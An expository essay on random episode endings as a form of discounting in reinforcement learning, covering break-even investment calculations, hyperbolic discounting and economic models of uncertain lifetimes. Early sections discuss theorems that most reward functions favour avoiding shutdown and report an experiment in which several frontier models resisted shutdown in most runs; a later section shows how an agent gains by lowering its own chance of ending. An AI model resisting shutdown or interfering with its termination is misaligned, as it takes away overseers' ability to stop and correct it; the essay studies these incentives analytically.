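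Any reward function under which shutting down is best can be changed by swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly, so carrying on is better after the swap if the discounted number of visits to that state is greater than 1. With n such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, the share is at least 90%.

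Krakovna and Kramar list a high γ among their assumptions, and n reaches its maximum only as γ approaches 1. The farther away the states are, the higher γ must be. If the agent reaches a state k steps later than it would have reached shutdown, and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is (1−p)^k/p. This is the benefit term of the break-even formula with b = 1, so the theorem's condition holds exactly when an investment with a cost of 1 and a build time of k is worth making.

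That condition is easy to meet. At p = 0.05, it holds for every state up to 58 steps away, and at p = 0.2, for every state up to 7 steps away. A robot that can move in four directions on an open grid, and stop wherever it likes, has more than 100 squares within 7 steps. The theorem would therefore still apply to at least 99% of reward functions, even though an average episode lasts only five steps. In this model, an agent that refuses to shut down gives up a single reward and starts to benefit quickly, so random endings discourage this kind of investment least.

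The result depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. Turner and colleagues instead have the agent stay in the shutdown state and receive its reward repeatedly. Under that convention, the swapping argument would fail for any state that takes longer to reach than shutdown, unless γ were close enough to 1 for the delay not to matter.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. One complaint is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the feared outcome is that AI systems take enough resources to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from one to the other. The break-even formula gives this complaint some support. Avoiding shutdown may take an agent only a few steps, but large-scale resource acquisition would probably be slow and require a large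 investment, and its value depends much more on γ.

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, for every γ below 1. Either this is true and gives us an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, Thorstad argues, counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

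The objection is strong against counting arguments, but it doesn't affect the older, simpler argument that an agent with a goal in the outside world can't achieve it from Dreamland. The parcel robot would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it sorts no parcels in either, however many states each contains. This older argument requires an assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorems were meant to avoid.

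Thorstad also argues that what an agent would do if we shuffled its rewards is little evidence of what it will do with the rewards it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might rob her if their preferences were shuffled, but it is not just luck that they have the preferences they do. Training similarly selects some values over others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

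*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar, whose theorem needs both weak discounting and the assumption that every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible because models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and these guide them in new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a model trained to respect requests in many settings would probably carry some of that respect over to a new request to shut down.

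One reply is that the conclusion holds even if the reward functions are not all equally likely. If training makes each reward function that favours shutdown w times as likely as any one of its n counterparts, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n+w). With n = 100, this lower bound is 91% for w = 10 and 9% for w = 1,000. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly training favours obedience relative to the number of alternatives, which the theorem cannot be used to estimate. If Thorstad is right about how models generalise, w could be very large, and counting more states would not help, because the model would treat them as similar.

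Experiments are also relevant, since some trained models do resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. The study shows that training does not reliably produce obedience by default, which counts against a very large w in at least some situations. But clear instructions changed the behaviour a great deal, which is hard to explain if models' goals are a random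 draw from all the goals that fit their training.

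## Does uncertainty about episode length always discourage investment?

Uncertainty about episode length doesn't always discourage investment. A random ending lowers the value of a lasting investment if the episode would otherwise have gone on. But if a random ending replaces a fixed time limit and the average length stays the same, the investment is usually worth more. To see why, we need to know how to weight later steps under any distribution of lengths.

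### Weights for any distribution of lengths

The general rule, from *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, is that the discount on step t is the survival probability, provided that the agent can neither see the episode's length in advance nor affect it:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(L−1)] = P(L > 0)E[r₀] + P(L > 1)E[r₁] + P(L > 2)E[r₂] + …

The proof is the same as for a constant chance of ending, except that it stops before replacing P(L > t) with (1−p)^t. A fixed limit of 20 steps is a special case, with a weight of 1 on steps 0 to 19 and 0 on all later steps.

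The rule also works in reverse. Any list of weights that starts at 1, never rises and has a finite sum describes some distribution of episode lengths, and each drop in the list gives the probability of ending at that point. For example, the weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 describe episodes that last one step half the time and three steps the other half. The sum has to be finite because the weights are survival probabilities, which add up to the average length. If the weights shrank as slowly as 1/(t+1), the average length would be infinite, and so would the expected benefit of the robot's tool, which would make the tool worth getting no matter how much reward the robot gave up for it.

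The paper tested the rule on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 squares. In one test, every episode had a 5% chance of ending after each step, so the average length was 20 steps. A learning algorithm that used the survival probabilities lost less reward over 100 episodes than versions of a standard algorithm that planned for exactly 10, 20 or 30 steps, including the version with the correct average. For some other distributions of episode length, though, the best fixed-length version did equally well.

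### Adding a random ending or replacing a limit

In an endless episode without discounting, every step has a weight of 1. A survival probability can't exceed 1, so a random ending can only lower the value of a lasting benefit. The same is true when a random ending is added to an episode that already has a step limit. With a limit of 50 steps, the parcel robot would use its tool for 40 steps, for a net gain of 20 units. If the episode also has a 5% chance of ending after each step, the expected use falls to about 10 steps, and the robot has a net loss of about 10 units.

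Suppose the designer replaces a 20-step limit with the 5% chance of ending at each step. The average length is still 20, so the weights still add up to 20, but some of the weight has moved from the steps before the old limit to the steps after it. The robot's tool produces nothing in the first 10 steps, so the weight lost from those steps doesn't reduce the tool's value, while all the weight gained after step 20 increases it.

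In an episode of length L, an investment that takes d steps to build provides max(L − d, 0) steps of benefit, which is L − d if the episode outlasts the build time and zero otherwise. Plotted against L, the benefit is flat up to d and rises from there. It is therefore a convex function of L, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input.

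Uncertainty about episode length can increase the expected benefit of an investment. Suppose an investment takes 15 steps to build. In an episode of exactly 20 steps, the agent gets 5 steps of benefit. If a coin toss sets the length at 10 or 30 steps, the average length is still 20, but the agent gets either 0 or 15 steps of benefit, which is 7.5 on average. Compared with the 20-step episode, the longer one adds 10 steps of benefit, while the shorter one removes only 5 because the benefit cannot fall below zero.

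The next table gives the expected number of steps of benefit for three distributions, all with an average length of 20.

| Length of the episode | Standard deviation | Build time 10 | Build time 20 | Build time 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Any length from 1 to 39, equally likely | 11.3 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Constant 5% chance of ending | 19.5 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

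The robot's tool requires 20 units, so it is a bad investment in every row, although the loss shrinks from 10 units to 8. For slower projects, the change can turn a loss into a gain. An investment of 5 units that takes 20 steps to build and then yields 1 unit per step would lose all 5 units under the fixed limit, but it gains about 2 units on average under the constant chance of ending. A designer who replaces a fixed limit to discourage slow projects may therefore make some of them worthwhile.

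The effect is stronger if the robot invests in its tool gradually, as in the previous section. Switching from the fixed limit to the 5% chance of ending then cuts its loss from 10 units to 4.

The spread of episode lengths makes no difference if every possible episode is long enough to finish the building work. The benefit is then always L − d, so its average depends only on the average length. In an example from *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, consumers pay for all their education in the first period of life and earn more from that period onwards. If they can insure against dying early or late, the best amount of education depends only on the average length of life. If that average is 20 periods, they should keep buying education until the last unit of spending adds only 1/20 of a unit to each period's income.

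### Rare, very long episodes

The average episode length can also be far from the typical one. Suppose 99 episodes in 100 end after a single step and the other one lasts 1,901 steps. The average is again 20, but the expected benefit is 18.9 steps for a build time of 10 and 18.7 for a build time of 30. An agent that maximises its expected return should spend up to 18 units on such a tool, even though it will get no benefit from it 99 times out of 100.

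*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* notes that distributions with rare, very long episodes are common in practice, and that planning for the average length fails for them. Such distributions are also difficult for an agent that learns by trial and error. It might have to build the tool a hundred times before it sees any benefit, and it could easily stop trying before then. So a trained agent may invest less than the calculated optimum.

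### Single payments and tools that wear out

The convexity argument applies only when the benefit continues until the episode ends. If an investment pays once, at step d, its expected value depends only on the probability that the episode is still running at that step. More spread in episode length can raise or lower that probability, as the same three distributions show.

| Length of the episode | Payment at step 10 | Payment at step 20 | Payment at step 30 |
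|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Any length from 1 to 39, equally likely | 74% | 49% | 23% |
| Constant 5% chance of ending | 60% | 36% | 21% |

A reward at step 10 is certain under the fixed limit, so any uncertainty about episode length makes it less likely. Rewards at steps 20 and 30 are impossible under the fixed limit, so some uncertainty makes them more likely. Increasing the spread further, from the second row to the third, makes all three rewards less likely but raises the chance of a reward at step 40 from zero to 13%.

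A tool that wears out is an intermediate case. If the robot's tool stopped working after ten steps of use, the robot would get all ten steps under the fixed limit, but only 4.8 on average under the constant chance of ending. The extra weight on distant steps doesn't help, because the tool has broken by then. Whether uncertainty favours an investment therefore depends on how long the benefit lasts as well as how long it takes to arrive.

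### The value of knowing the length

So far the robot has had to decide without knowing how long a random episode would last. Suppose the length is still random, but the robot learns it at step 0. It would then build the tool only in episodes of more than 30 steps, where building it yields a net gain. The table compares this robot with one that knows only p.

| Chance of ending | Robot that knows only p | Average gain | Robot that knows the length | Average gain |
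|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | always builds | 20.9 | builds in 55% of episodes | 27.3 |
| 5% | never builds | 0 | builds in 21% of episodes | 4.3 |

Knowing the length raises the robot's average gain in both rows, but it makes the robot build less often in the first row and more often in the second. So not knowing the length can either encourage or discourage investment, even when the lengths themselves are the same.

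*On Uncertain Lifetimes* reaches the same conclusion about wealth. If people knew at birth how long they would live, they could match their education to their lifespan, and their average lifetime wealth would be higher. But they would not necessarily be better off, because once everyone knows a person's date of death, that person can no longer insure against the risk of outliving their money. The paper finds that if there were no education to plan, risk-averse people would prefer not to know.

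This also shows that *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* incorrectly states that a learner's regret, its shortfall against the best policy, is never larger under random endings than in the equivalent discounted task. The paper defines regret under random endings against a policy that knows each episode's length. At p = 0.02, a robot that always builds the tool has no regret in the discounted task, but it falls 6.4 units short of a robot that knows the length. The statement is correct if neither policy knows the length, and the mistake does not affect the rule for expected reward.

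### The end effect

When an agent knows which step will be the last, its incentive to invest disappears as that step approaches. Economists call such changes in behaviour end effects. The quick investment from the previous section requires 5 units, takes 2 steps to build and then yields half a unit per step. The table shows its expected net gain if the robot starts it at various points in an episode that is still running.

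| Starting step | Always 20 steps | Any length from 1 to 39 | Constant 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| 10 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| 15 | −3.5 | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| 20 | (episode over) | −1.0 | +4.0 |

At step 0, the distributions are almost equally good for this investment. Under the fixed limit, however, the robot should stop starting new investments after step 7. If all lengths from 1 to 39 are equally likely, it should stop after step 16. Randomness alone does not remove the end effect, because this distribution still has an upper limit and the chance of the episode ending after the current step rises from 2.6% at step 0 to 100% at step 38.

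A constant chance of ending removes it, because the expected time left never changes. Blanchard (1984), in *Debt, Deficits and Finite Horizons*, used this property to simplify a model of an economy. If people of every age face the same chance of death, they all have the same expected time left and spend the same share of their wealth, so their spending is easy to add up. Blanchard acknowledged that, as a result, the model cannot represent how behaviour changes over a lifetime.

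Pardo and colleagues observed the end effect in trained agents, including the simulated robot that threw itself forward just before its time ran out. They also built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 units. Each move carried a penalty of 1 unit, staying put carried none, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time walked to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away, so it kept taking penalties for journeys it could not finish.

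Another task from the same paper shows that an approaching time limit can change how much risk an agent should take. A car stuck in a queue earns a reward only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. With unlimited time, the car should wait, since it will reach the exit eventually. If it is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to adjust its driving accordingly, while agents without that information settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

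### Saving for an uncertain lifetime

The parcel robot values every unit of reward equally, but people usually get less out of each further unit they consume in a period, which complicates the effect of an uncertain horizon. In 1977, Levhari and Mirman added uncertainty to Yaari's model of lifetime consumption while keeping average lifespan the same. According to the summary of their result in *Uncertain Lifetime, Health Investment and Welfare* (Garcia-Sanchez and Pierrard, 2023), the possibility of a longer life makes people save more and the possibility of a shorter one makes them save less. The overall effect depends on the shape of the utility function, the return on savings and how strongly people discount the future.

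A small example shows why the shape matters. Suppose someone has 100 units to live on, with no other income, no interest and no impatience. A person who will live for exactly two periods spends 50 in each. Now suppose that life may last one, two or three periods, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average is still two. Let the value of one more unit be proportional to 1/c^σ, where c is consumption in that period and a larger σ means that extra units lose their value faster. The best amount to spend in the first period is then:

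| σ | Spending in the first period | Effect of uncertainty on saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | less saving |
| 1 | 50 | none |
| 2 | 42 | more saving |

At σ = 2, the person saves more because reaching the third period with almost nothing to spend would be very bad. At σ = 0.5, the risk of dying with unspent money matters more than the risk of running short. A person who valued all units equally, as the robot does, would spend all 100 immediately, because the first period is the only one they are sure to reach.

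Unlike the robot's tool, savings do not produce more over a longer life. Without interest, each unit saved pays for one unit of consumption at one later date, so it resembles a single payment. Annuities, which pay an income for as long as the holder lives, can remove the conflict. In the simplest model in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, people who can buy fairly priced annuities and life insurance spend the same amount in every period, as if they were certain to live for the average time.

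Economists have disagreed about which effect is stronger for people without annuities. An influential 1981 study by Davies, as described by Leung (2000) in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, found that under plausible assumptions, uncertainty makes retired people spend their savings more slowly. Leung repeated the analysis but included the date at which savings run out for good, and found the opposite in almost every case. Leung also proved that people with a pension, no annuities, no wish to leave an inheritance and no way to borrow will use up all their savings before the maximum possible age. This is another end effect under a random but bounded length, since the chance of surviving falls to zero as that age approaches.

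Health spending resembles the robot's tool more closely, because it slows a decline that harms a person for the rest of their life. Garcia-Sanchez and Pierrard fitted a model of health spending to American data, in which the average age at death was about 80 and the standard deviation 16 years. When the chance of death depended only on age, greater uncertainty with the same average lifespan raised spending. Greater uncertainty lowered spending when the chance of death depended on frailty, but in that version they held the average frailty at death constant instead of the average age. Frailty builds up faster as people get older, so people who die very frail live only slightly longer than average, while those who die at low frailty die much earlier. Greater uncertainty therefore shortened the average life, which gave people less reason to invest in their health.

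## What if the agent does not know how likely the ending is?

If the chance of ending is constant but unknown, an agent should become more willing to invest the longer the episode lasts, because each step it survives is evidence that the chance is low. Even at step 0, it should give distant rewards more weight than it would if it knew the chance equaled its average guess.

### Learning from survival

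Suppose a coin toss before each episode sets the chance of ending after each step to either 1% or 10%, and the robot doesn't see the result. At the start, its expected chance of ending is 5.5% per step. In 100 such episodes, about 50 are low-risk and 50 are high-risk. After 30 steps, about 37 of the low-risk episodes are still running, but only about 2 of the high-risk ones. A robot that is still running at step 30 can therefore be about 95% sure that it is in a low-risk episode, and its expected chance of ending falls to about 1.5% per step.

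Applying Bayes' rule one step at a time gives the same result. Each step survived multiplies the odds in favour of the low value by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The last column of the table shows the tool's expected benefit if the robot starts building at that point, before subtracting the 20 units for building it.

| Steps survived | Probability that p is 0.01 | Expected chance of ending | Expected benefit of the tool |
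|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 47 |
| 10 | 72% | 3.5% | 66 |
| 20 | 87% | 2.2% | 79 |
| 30 | 95% | 1.5% | 86 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.1% | 90 |

The 47 units at step 0 are the average of 90 units at p = 0.01 and 3.5 units at p = 0.10. If the robot knew that p was 0.055, the expected benefit would be about 10 units. The tool is therefore worth giving up 20 units for when p is uncertain, but not when p is known to be 0.055.

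Most of this difference comes from episode length. Episodes average 55 steps when the coin flip determines p, but only 18 when p is always 0.055. With a known p of 1/55, which also gives an average of 55 steps, the tool's benefit would be about 46 units. So a robot that puts its average guess of p into the break-even formula badly undervalues the tool, while one that uses the average episode length gets close to the right answer, at least in this example.

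Not knowing p also gives the robot a reason to wait. When p is known, a robot that can build at any step should build immediately or never. Here, without knowing p, it does best to wait until step 9, by which time many of the high-risk episodes have ended. It then gains 29 units on average, versus 27 if it builds immediately. (If someone told it the result of the coin toss, it would build only in low-risk episodes and gain 35.) Waiting matters more when the tool takes more units to build. If it took 60 units, building at step 0 would lose 13 units on average, but waiting until step 31 would gain 10.

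### Sozou's argument

In 1998, Peter Sozou used this kind of uncertainty to explain a pattern in how people and animals value delayed rewards. The weight on step t is still the survival probability, now averaged over the possible values of p. In the coin-toss example, the weight is the average of 0.99^t and 0.90^t, which is 18% at step 100. A known p of 0.055 would give 0.3%.

At each step, the weight is multiplied by 1 minus the expected chance of ending, given that the episode has lasted so far. This factor rises from 0.945 at step 0 to about 0.985 at step 30, so the weight shrinks by a smaller proportion as time passes, unlike a geometric curve, which shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

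Sozou allowed a whole range of hazard rates. Fedus and colleagues restate the derivation in continuous time, where an agent facing a constant hazard rate λ survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's prior belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the survival probability over this prior gives:

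∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Discounting by 1/(1 + kt) is called hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. In Sozou's model, this change in preference is reasonable for someone who doubts the promise, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another day. The expected hazard rate after surviving until time t is k/(1 + kt), so with k = 0.05 it falls to half its initial value after 20 steps.

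Other priors give other curves. If every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Schultheis and colleagues use a more general prior, the gamma distribution, which gives a weight of 1/(1 + t/β)^α. They prove that α must be above 1 for a steady positive reward to have a finite total value. Sozou's exponential prior is the case α = 1, which makes hazard rates near zero so probable that the average episode length is infinite, as with the weights 1/(t+1) in the previous section. The formula 1/(1 + kt) therefore only makes sense for an investment like the robot's tool if something else limits the length of the episode.

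Hyperbolic discounting can favour an earlier reward where exponential discounting favours a later one. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example of an agent on a grid choosing between several targets. One target gives an average reward of 20 units at step 1, and another gives 35 at step 3. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, the second is better, at 17.9 units against 16. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the first is better, at 10 units against 8.75, because the hyperbolic curve falls more steeply at first and is flatter only later.

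An agent can lower its estimate of the risk as it survives, even when the true risk is growing. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, studied people who don't know how frail they are and whose risk of death rises exponentially with age. With an exponential prior over frailty, the expected risk among survivors still falls as long as the risk's growth rate is below the initial expected risk. For example, if the expected risk starts at 5% per step and the risk at each level of frailty grows by 2% per step, the expected risk among survivors falls towards 2% per step.

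### When does an agent reverse its plan?

An agent that discounts hyperbolically may abandon an investment halfway, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that gives 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, the agent applies the same weights starting from the present. Exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising.

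If the weights represent a risk of ending, the agent shouldn't reapply them from the beginning after it survives a step. It should instead lower its estimate of the risk, because it has survived. Its chance of surviving the next step is then (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 instead of 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4, and the agent exercises as planned.

Correct updating never changes how the agent ranks its remaining plans. At step n, the probability of still running at a later step t is P(L > t)/P(L > n), so every remaining weight is divided by the same number. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general version of this result. They show that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when its later weights are a rescaled copy of its original ones. If the agent instead restarts the same list of weights at every step, only geometric discounting has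 this property.

Restarting the clock can make an agent lose a lot of reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward at any time, but the reward grows a little with each step the agent waits. The agent always plans to collect the reward at the next step, but when that step comes it postpones again, so it never collects anything.

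Halevy illustrates updating with a world in which some promises are always kept and others never are. A person might prefer $100 now to $110 in a year, because the promise may be worthless, but prefer $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten, because both depend on the same promise. If the $100 becomes available after ten years, the person knows the promise is good and still prefers to wait. Halevy shows that unknown hazards never make someone who updates this way change plans, provided any pure impatience is geometric. He also noted that every experiment he knew of on this pattern had asked people about their preferences at a single point in time. Those experiments showed that people care less about distant delays, but not that people later change their minds.

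Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), separate two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". The first compares different decisions at different distances, as Sozou did, and the second concerns a single decision that a person reconsiders as it approaches. An example of the second is someone who plans in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, then puts it off when April comes. Sozou's model can't explain this change. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it even predicts the opposite, since survival should make the person more patient. That is true if each option could disappear separately, because the survival of both would give the person extra evidence. But if one ending would remove both options, as in an episode, the comparison between the two dates does not change.

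One explanation for why an animal changes its choice while waiting is that rewards sometimes arrive early. A bird may choose to wait for a large reward partly because it might come sooner than expected. As time passes and the reward doesn't come, an early arrival becomes less likely, and the bird may do better to switch to a smaller reward that is due soon. So an agent can have good reason to change its choice when it learns something new about the rewards themselves as time passes.

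### The Pathworld experiment

Fedus and colleagues tested Sozou's idea in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent's only decision is which path to follow. The first path has 1 step and a reward of 1 at its end, the second has 4 steps and a reward of 2, the third has 9 steps and a reward of 3, and so on. During training, no episode ended early. During the test, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05, and if the episode ended before the agent finished its path, the agent got nothing.

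The agent learned separate values for each of many discount factors, then combined them in a weighted sum to approximate hyperbolic discounting. This works because the hyperbolic curve is an average of geometric ones. Fedus and colleagues compared the agent's estimate of each path's value with the true average reward under the hidden hazards. They repeated the comparison with hazard rates drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean, and tried agents with the wrong k. The table gives the mean squared errors.

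| Discounting used by the agent | Error, exponential hazards | Error, uniform hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | |
| Geometric, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 0.266 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 0.470 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 4.029 |

With the right prior, the hyperbolic agent was almost exact, while the best single discount factor, 0.975, had an error of 0.566. An agent using that factor still picked the right path but misjudged the others. It valued a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.8, when the true value is about 1.7. An agent that used the average hazard would have a γ of about 0.95, which did much worse. Using the average is the same error as valuing the robot's tool at p = 0.055.

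When the prior was wrong, only the agent whose k was twice the true value beat the best single γ. The agents with k = 0.025 and k = 0.2 did worse. With uniform hazards, the hyperbolic agent's advantage was small. Fedus and colleagues still conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable when the prior is wrong, but these results show that a well-chosen single γ can be better than a badly chosen prior. Choosing γ well also requires some knowledge of the hazards.

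Fedus and colleagues then tried hyperbolic discounting on 19 Atari video games, and it improved on a strong standard agent in 14 of them. But an agent that learned the same range of values and acted on a single discount factor did about as well, so the gain seems to have come from learning over several horizons at once. Sozou's argument would predict this, since these games have no hidden hazard that changes from one episode to the next.

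Pathworld also can't show whether an agent learns from survival, because the agent never makes a second decision. Schultheis and colleagues point out that the method of Fedus and colleagues produces a fixed policy that ignores how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues built a version whose policy depends on the time step and whose weights are always measured from the start of the episode. It learned faster and scored higher than the fixed version in a simple environment, and did better on Atari games.

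### The investment task

Schultheis and colleagues studied an agent that receives a steady income and continually chooses whether to spend it, for an immediate reward of 0.1 per unit of time, or put it in a bank account. The account pays interest, which also counts as reward, at a rate that drifts randomly between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is constant but unknown to the agent, whose prior over it is a gamma distribution with a mean of 3 per unit of time.

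The agent spent its income at first and later began to invest. An agent that was certain of a hazard rate of 3 never switched. We can see why by asking what one invested unit earns, ignoring the drift in interest. It pays interest for as long as the agent survives, so investing is better when the interest rate multiplied by the expected remaining time is greater than 1. For the agent that is certain, the expected remaining time is always 1/3, so investing never pays. For the uncertain agent that has survived until time t, it is (1 + t)/2. With an interest rate of 0.5, this agent should start to invest at time 3. (The account has a maximum balance, and once it is full there is no reason to add more.)

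Under this prior, an agent has only a 1 in 64 chance of surviving until time 3. Even an agent with the maximum interest rate of 1, which should switch at time 1, has only a 1 in 8 chance of surviving until then. So the switch greatly changes what surviving agents do, but it affects a small share of episodes.

An observer can also learn something about an agent's beliefs from when it switches. Schultheis and colleagues inferred the priors of simulated agents from their switching times, and the best-fitting priors were close to the true ones. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally and that the observer already knows its rewards.

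### What happens if the designer varies the chance of ending?

A designer might vary p from one episode to the next to expose the agent to a wider range of situations. This makes agents in long episodes more willing to invest, even if the average p stays the same. In the coin-toss example, a robot at step 31 would give up 60 units for a tool that it would be wrong to acquire at step 0.

The agent can learn this by trial and error, without reasoning about probabilities, because about 95% of the episodes that reach step 30 are low-risk ones, so investments made at that point usually prove worthwhile. The agent does need some way to tell how long the episode has lasted, such as a clock or a memory of earlier steps, because otherwise it can't treat step 30 differently from step 0.

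A constant but initially unknown p is less of a problem for the designer, because the agent can learn it over many episodes. After 100 episodes, the average length it has seen will typically be within about 10% of the true average. The agent is then mostly certain of p and has little reason to become more patient during an episode. When p varies between episodes, the agent can learn only the range of possible values from earlier episodes and has to estimate p again in each new one. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent able to estimate the hazard rate of its environment could go back to a single matching discount factor. If the agent can tell from the start which kind of episode it is in, it will invest in the low-risk ones.

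There are two ways to vary p without encouraging agents that survive a long time to invest. One is to draw a new value at every step instead of once per episode. The agent then learns nothing about later steps by surviving, and the coin-toss example becomes equivalent to a constant p of 5.5%. The other is to keep every possible value above the break-even point, because the expected chance of ending can't fall below the lowest value, however long an episode lasts. If p were either 4% or 7%, the average would still be 5.5%, but both values are above the tool's break-even point of 3.5%, so the robot would never have a reason to build it.

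## What changes when the agent can influence the ending?

A chance of ending at each step is equivalent to a discount factor only if the agent can't influence that chance. Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 unit per step, and a worn power cable gives each step a 5% chance of being its last. The robot's expected return is 1/0.05, or 20 units. Repairing the cable to cut that chance to 1% would raise the expected return to 100 units, so the repair is worth up to 80 units. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 in an endless episode also has an expected return of 20 units, but none of its actions can change the discount factor.

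### The value of postponing the end

Repairing the cable is an instrumental investment, but random endings discourage it much less than they discourage the robot's tool. Suppose the robot pays for the repair at step 0 and the repair takes effect after k steps. If the chance of ending is p₀ before the repair and p₁ after it, the repair adds

(1−p₀)^k × (1/p₁ − 1/p₀)

to the expected return. The table compares a repair that brings the chance of ending down to 1% with the robot's tool. None of the figures subtracts what the robot gives up at step 0.

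| Chance of ending at the start | Immediate repair | Repair that takes 10 steps | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| 5% | 80 | 48 | 12 |
| 10% | 90 | 31 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 95 | 10 | 0.5 |

A higher chance of ending makes the tool less valuable but the immediate repair more valuable. The slower repair is worth most when the chance is about 4%, because above that the robot often stops before the repair takes effect. (If the repair instead divided the chance of ending by five, its value would fall from 200 units at a starting chance of 2% to 40 at 10%.) So a designer who raises the chance of ending to discourage slow investments may strengthen the incentive to interfere with the ending.

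The repair can also make other investments worthwhile. It lowers the chance of ending to below the tool's break-even point, so building the tool adds another 70 units. A robot that repairs the cable and builds the tool gains about 150 units before subtracting what the repair takes, almost twice as much as from the repair alone.

An explicit discount factor limits how much the robot can gain by making the episode less likely to end. If the robot also discounts by 0.95 per step, its expected return is 10.3 units before an immediate repair and 16.8 after it, a gain of only about 6.6. Even removing the risk completely would add only 9.7, because a discounted reward of 1 per step can never add up to more than 20. Without the explicit discount there is no such limit, and cutting the chance of ending to 0.1% per step would raise the expected return to 1,000 units. The discount doesn't remove the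 incentive, though, and the robot should still make the repair if doing so takes nothing away from its work.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

When the chance of ending depends on the state s and the action a, the recursive equation for the value of a state becomes:

V(s) = E[r + (1 − p(s,a))V(s′)]

If an action lowers the chance of ending by ε without changing anything else, it raises the expected return by ε times V(s′), the value of carrying on. The agent therefore gains by delaying the end when that value is positive and by hastening it when negative. If the parcel robot earned −1 at every step, the repair would lower its expected return from −20 to −100, and the robot would do better to cut the cable.

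This means adding the same number to every reward can change what the agent should do. Suppose a careless policy earns 1 unit per step and has a 5% chance of ending the episode at each step, while a careful one earns 0.3 units per step and has a 1% chance. The table shows how their values change if the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward.

| | Careless policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
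| Random ending, original rewards | 20 | 30 |
| Random ending, 0.5 subtracted | 10 | −20 |
| Endless episode with γ = 0.95, original rewards | 20 | 6 |
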